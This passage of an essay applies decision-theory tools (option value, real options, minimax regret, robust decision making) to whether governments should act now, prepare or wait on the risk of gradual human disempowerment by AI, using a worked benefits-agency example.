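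An enormous loss doesn't determine whether to act now or wait either. If the loss is large enough, the costs of intervening and preparing become negligible, and the best policy is the one that prevents the largest share of the loss. In the example, acting now is better because it prevents 90% of the loss, while preparing and then waiting prevents 76%, since 95% of real threats produce a warning and the later measure prevents 80% of the loss. But an early rule written for the wrong technology might prevent only half of the loss, in which case the society should prepare and wait, however large the loss. Weitzman's argument is therefore a stronger reason to take the threat seriously than to act at any particular time.

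### Rules with extreme costs

The same reasoning applies to the measures meant to prevent the loss. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) warn that overly strong AI regulation would reduce experimentation and worsen underinvestment in innovation. These are ordinary losses, which a larger K could represent. Extreme losses are also possible, for example if a government used its power over AI to entrench itself or a broad ban delayed medical progress for decades.

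Suppose the intervention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of 10,000. This adds 10 to the expected loss of acting now, raising it from 12 to 22, so acting now becomes worse than never acting. A prepared society intervenes in only 23% of cases, so the same danger adds 2.3 to the expected loss of preparing, bringing it to 10.9.

Nobody can say whether one in a thousand is the right figure here or for disempowerment. An analyst who counts remote disasters on one side has to look for them on the other, though the two sides needn't cancel out. A rule that requires a person to decide disability claims has no obvious way of causing a catastrophe, while a worldwide licence for all advanced computing might have several. Narrow measures are therefore easier to defend when Weitzman's argument is applied to the measures themselves.

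### Losses that money can't measure

The example puts money and human influence on one scale, so that a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as spending 10. Many people would refuse to trade one for the other. They may think that self-government can't be priced, or that savings for taxpayers can't make up for a claimant losing the right to a human decision.

Break-even analysis can still help people who refuse to put a price on a loss but can compare it with other things. With a 20% probability of the threat, preparing is the cheapest choice if the loss would be between about 2.5 and 22 times the cost of the intervention, and acting now is best above that range. A citizen who would never put a number on self-government may be quite sure that it's worth more than 22 times the wages of some caseworkers. The comparison is harder for a measure that would cost a tenth of national income.

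Others would treat self-government as a right that no saving can outweigh, which amounts to treating its loss as infinite. But nearly every policy has some small effect on how much influence people have, so a government that could never trade influence for anything else would have little room for other aims. It would also have to compare different kinds of influence. If voters want the faster software, for example, a limit on delegation protects their long-term control by overruling their present choice.

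AI may also change the values by which people judge the loss. Suppose that after twenty years of relying on AI advisers, most people no longer care whether officials or machines decide their claims, and would put the loss at 20 instead of 100. The early intervention, which cost 10, would be worthwhile by today's standards but not by theirs, because they would put the expected loss it prevented at only 3.6.

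Present values have no automatic priority. People have often been right to abandon what their grandparents cared about, and a society that froze its values to keep its options open would lose something too. How values change seems more important than whether they do. If people have compared human and automated decisions and can still choose either, their indifference deserves respect. It deserves less if it comes from systems that reward them for agreeing, or if they have never known anything else. Sharma and colleagues found that users often preferred the conversations most likely to disempower them, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction alone.

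Changing values also weaken the case for waiting, because the option value of waiting depends on later decision-makers wanting what today's society wants. If there's a 30% chance that later citizens won't mind the loss and will ignore the warning, preparing and then waiting costs 12.3 by today's values, slightly more than acting now.

### When waiting isn't a real option

Even good estimates would be misleading if the society didn't hold an option. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, examined this problem for companies that invest in new technologies step by step. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* takes its three conditions from their article: a credible right, a bounded downside and a real later decision. Adner and Levinthal put the most weight on the decision. They argue that a series of small payments is flexible because the company can stop making them, not because the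 payments are small.

Real options are modelled on financial options. The holder of a financial option can't influence the share price, sees that price clearly and knows in advance when using the option would pay. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see". They contrast it with "act and see", where a company learns through its own efforts and keeps discovering new things to try. The more a company relies on "act and see", the less options theory applies.

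Waiting to act on disempowerment meets these conditions poorly. Disempowerment itself makes the right to intervene later less credible. A society that waits also risks the whole loss, which has no natural bound, whereas the buyer of a financial option can lose only its price. The signal depends on what society does, since the agencies that delegate decisions also shape the evidence about them. And if harms appear only through use, as Gans assumes, a society that doesn't use AI can't observe them while it waits.

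The later decision may be the weakest point. Adner and Levinthal observe that a company can prove that a project works but never that it won't. Researchers who miss a target can always ask for more time, a different method or another market. Managers at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that were formally marked for closure but kept getting reprieves. A benefit agency that failed its drill could promise a refresher course, or point out that next year's software will explain its decisions better. Each excuse might be reasonable, but together they could postpone the decision until nobody was left who could decide a claim.

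Incentives make this worse. An executive with many projects holds each one as an option and can abandon it, but stopping a project may end the careers of the people working on it. For example, a minister who oversees a hundred agencies can close one automation project without much trouble, but the manager who built it will fight to keep it.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set a narrow purpose, fixed milestones and a strict deadline in advance. The test that Guerreiro and colleagues propose ends in a fixed decision of this kind. But an unsuccessful trial may reveal something valuable that nobody was looking for. An agency that fails its drill might find that caseworkers do better with half of the software than with all or none of it, and a strict rule would end the trial before the agency could use that discovery. Adner and Levinthal wrote in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that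 critics who saw only a problem of implementation had overlooked this trade-off.

A limited trial in a few agencies can therefore be a real option. The general spread of AI through an economy mostly isn't one, because nobody set its scope, its end date or the finding that would stop it. Adner and Levinthal suggest judging companies by their behavior, since those that truly manage options should abandon projects earlier and more often than others. The same check would work for a government that claims to keep its options open on AI. If it has run fifty trials and never ended one, it may have been lucky, but more likely it has no working way to stop them.

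### Minimax regret

Some decision rules need no probability. The statistician Leonard Savage described one in 1951, now known as minimax regret. A choice's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that state. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to the running example, averaging over whether a warning appears.

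| Choice | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it isn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Act now | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait unprepared | 60 | 2 | 40 |
| Prepare, then wait | 36.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 |

The rule favours acting now, and would do so as long as intervening cost less than about 17. Because it ignores the probability of the threat, it would favour acting now even if everybody agreed that the probability was one in a thousand, when acting now has an expected cost of 10 and never acting has an expected cost of 0.1. Ignoring the probability makes sense only when people know nothing about it.

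An odder weakness is that adding an option the rule would never select can change its recommendation. Suppose a minister proposes subsidising delegation, which would gain 8 if there's no threat but raise the loss to 150 if there is. The subsidy's largest regret is 130, so the rule would never select it. But because the subsidy would be the best choice if there were no threat, adding it raises the largest regret of acting now from 10 to 18. Preparing, whose largest regret is still 16.4, becomes the recommended choice. Anyone who controls the list of proposals could use this to influence the result.

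In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord criticises choosing plans to minimise regret. His example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within that time at about 20%. An author who was overtaken just before publication would feel like "a chump", but the chance of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. That reduction hardly matters if the alternative would achieve a tenth as much as the book. He adds that no textbook on rationality recommends basing decisions on whether one might feel foolish.

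Ord is talking about the feeling of regret, not the formal minimax regret rule in textbooks, and the two can disagree. Suppose a book would achieve 10 and a quick project 1. An author who writes the book and is overtaken regrets losing 1, while an author who chooses the quick project and isn't overtaken regrets losing 9, so minimax regret favours the book. The feeling is misleading because it reflects only the first regret. A legislator who fears ridicule for an unnecessary limit on AI makes the same mistake, noticing the possible regret of 10 but not the 80 from never acting. Ord advises maximising expected value, which is harder to do for disempowerment because it requires a probability that is unknown.

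### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out another approach to problems of this kind, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst tests each policy in many possible futures, looks for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, and then studies the futures in which it fails to find ways to improve it.

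A small version for the running example uses 18 futures. Each combines a threat probability of 5%, 20% or 40%, an intervention cost of 5, 10 or 20, and a government that acts on either all warnings or 60% of them. A policy counts as acceptable in a future if its expected cost is within 5 of the best policy's. Preparing is acceptable in 15 futures, acting now in 12, waiting unprepared in 9 and never acting in 7.

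In all three futures where preparing does badly, the government ignores many warnings, and either the threat is fairly likely or the intervention is cheap. A law that takes effect automatically when agencies fail their drills, for example, could improve preparation. The government can also watch how officials respond to the first few failed drills. If officials ignored those failures, they would be in one of the futures where acting now is better.

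Ord recommends something broadly similar, comparing uncertainty about AI to living near a volcano. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years, the mayor can't simply pick the more convenient forecast. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later.

But robust decision making doesn't get rid of the probabilities entirely. Counting futures treats each as equally important, and the analyst decides which ones to include. If the analyst left out those with a 5% probability of the threat, acting now would be acceptable in 10 of the remaining 12 futures and preparing in only nine. An analyst who thinks 5% is too low to consider would therefore recommend a different option from one who includes it, even though both use the same method and neither claims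 to know how likely disempowerment is.
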